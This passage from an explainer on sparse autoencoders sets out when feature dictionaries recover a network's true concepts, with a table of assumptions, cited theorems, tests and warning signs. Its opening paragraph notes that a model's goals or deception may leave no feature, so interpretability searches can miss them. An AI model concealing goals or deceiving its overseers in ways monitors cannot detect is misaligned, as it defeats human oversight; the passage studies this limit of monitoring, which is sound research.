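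A network could also act on something without representing it as a direction. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search favoured it, without storing the reason anywhere. Smith raises the same possibility for goals and deception. Peng and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that wider SAEs only produce narrower features, but a search for features can't rule out behaviour that has no corresponding feature.

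### The assumptions and their tests

| Assumption | Theorem | Test | Warning sign | What remains untestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts add up, in perpendicular directions | Uselis and colleagues: necessary for probes that transfer stably | Average the activations by concept, then compute R² and the cosines between concepts | Low R², or large errors on particular combinations | Additivity on combinations without examples |
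| Few concepts are active, and their sums stay distinct | Restricted isometry, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe it: one sparse description per activation | Plant known combinations and try to recover them | Recovery breaks down at the number of features that real inputs use | The true directions and the true number of active concepts |
| The data combine the concepts in enough ways | Peng and colleagues: only one efficient dictionary | Count how often concepts occur apart, and retrain with other seeds and data | Two concepts almost never occur apart, or features vanish between runs | Whether a feature that appears in every run is a true concept |
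| A concept looks the same in new contexts | Mahajan and colleagues, and Lachapelle and colleagues for curved decoders: correct extrapolation to new combinations | Compare the concept's vector across contexts, and withhold combinations within reach | The vectors differ by more than noise explains | Contexts that nobody has sampled, and behaviour without a feature |
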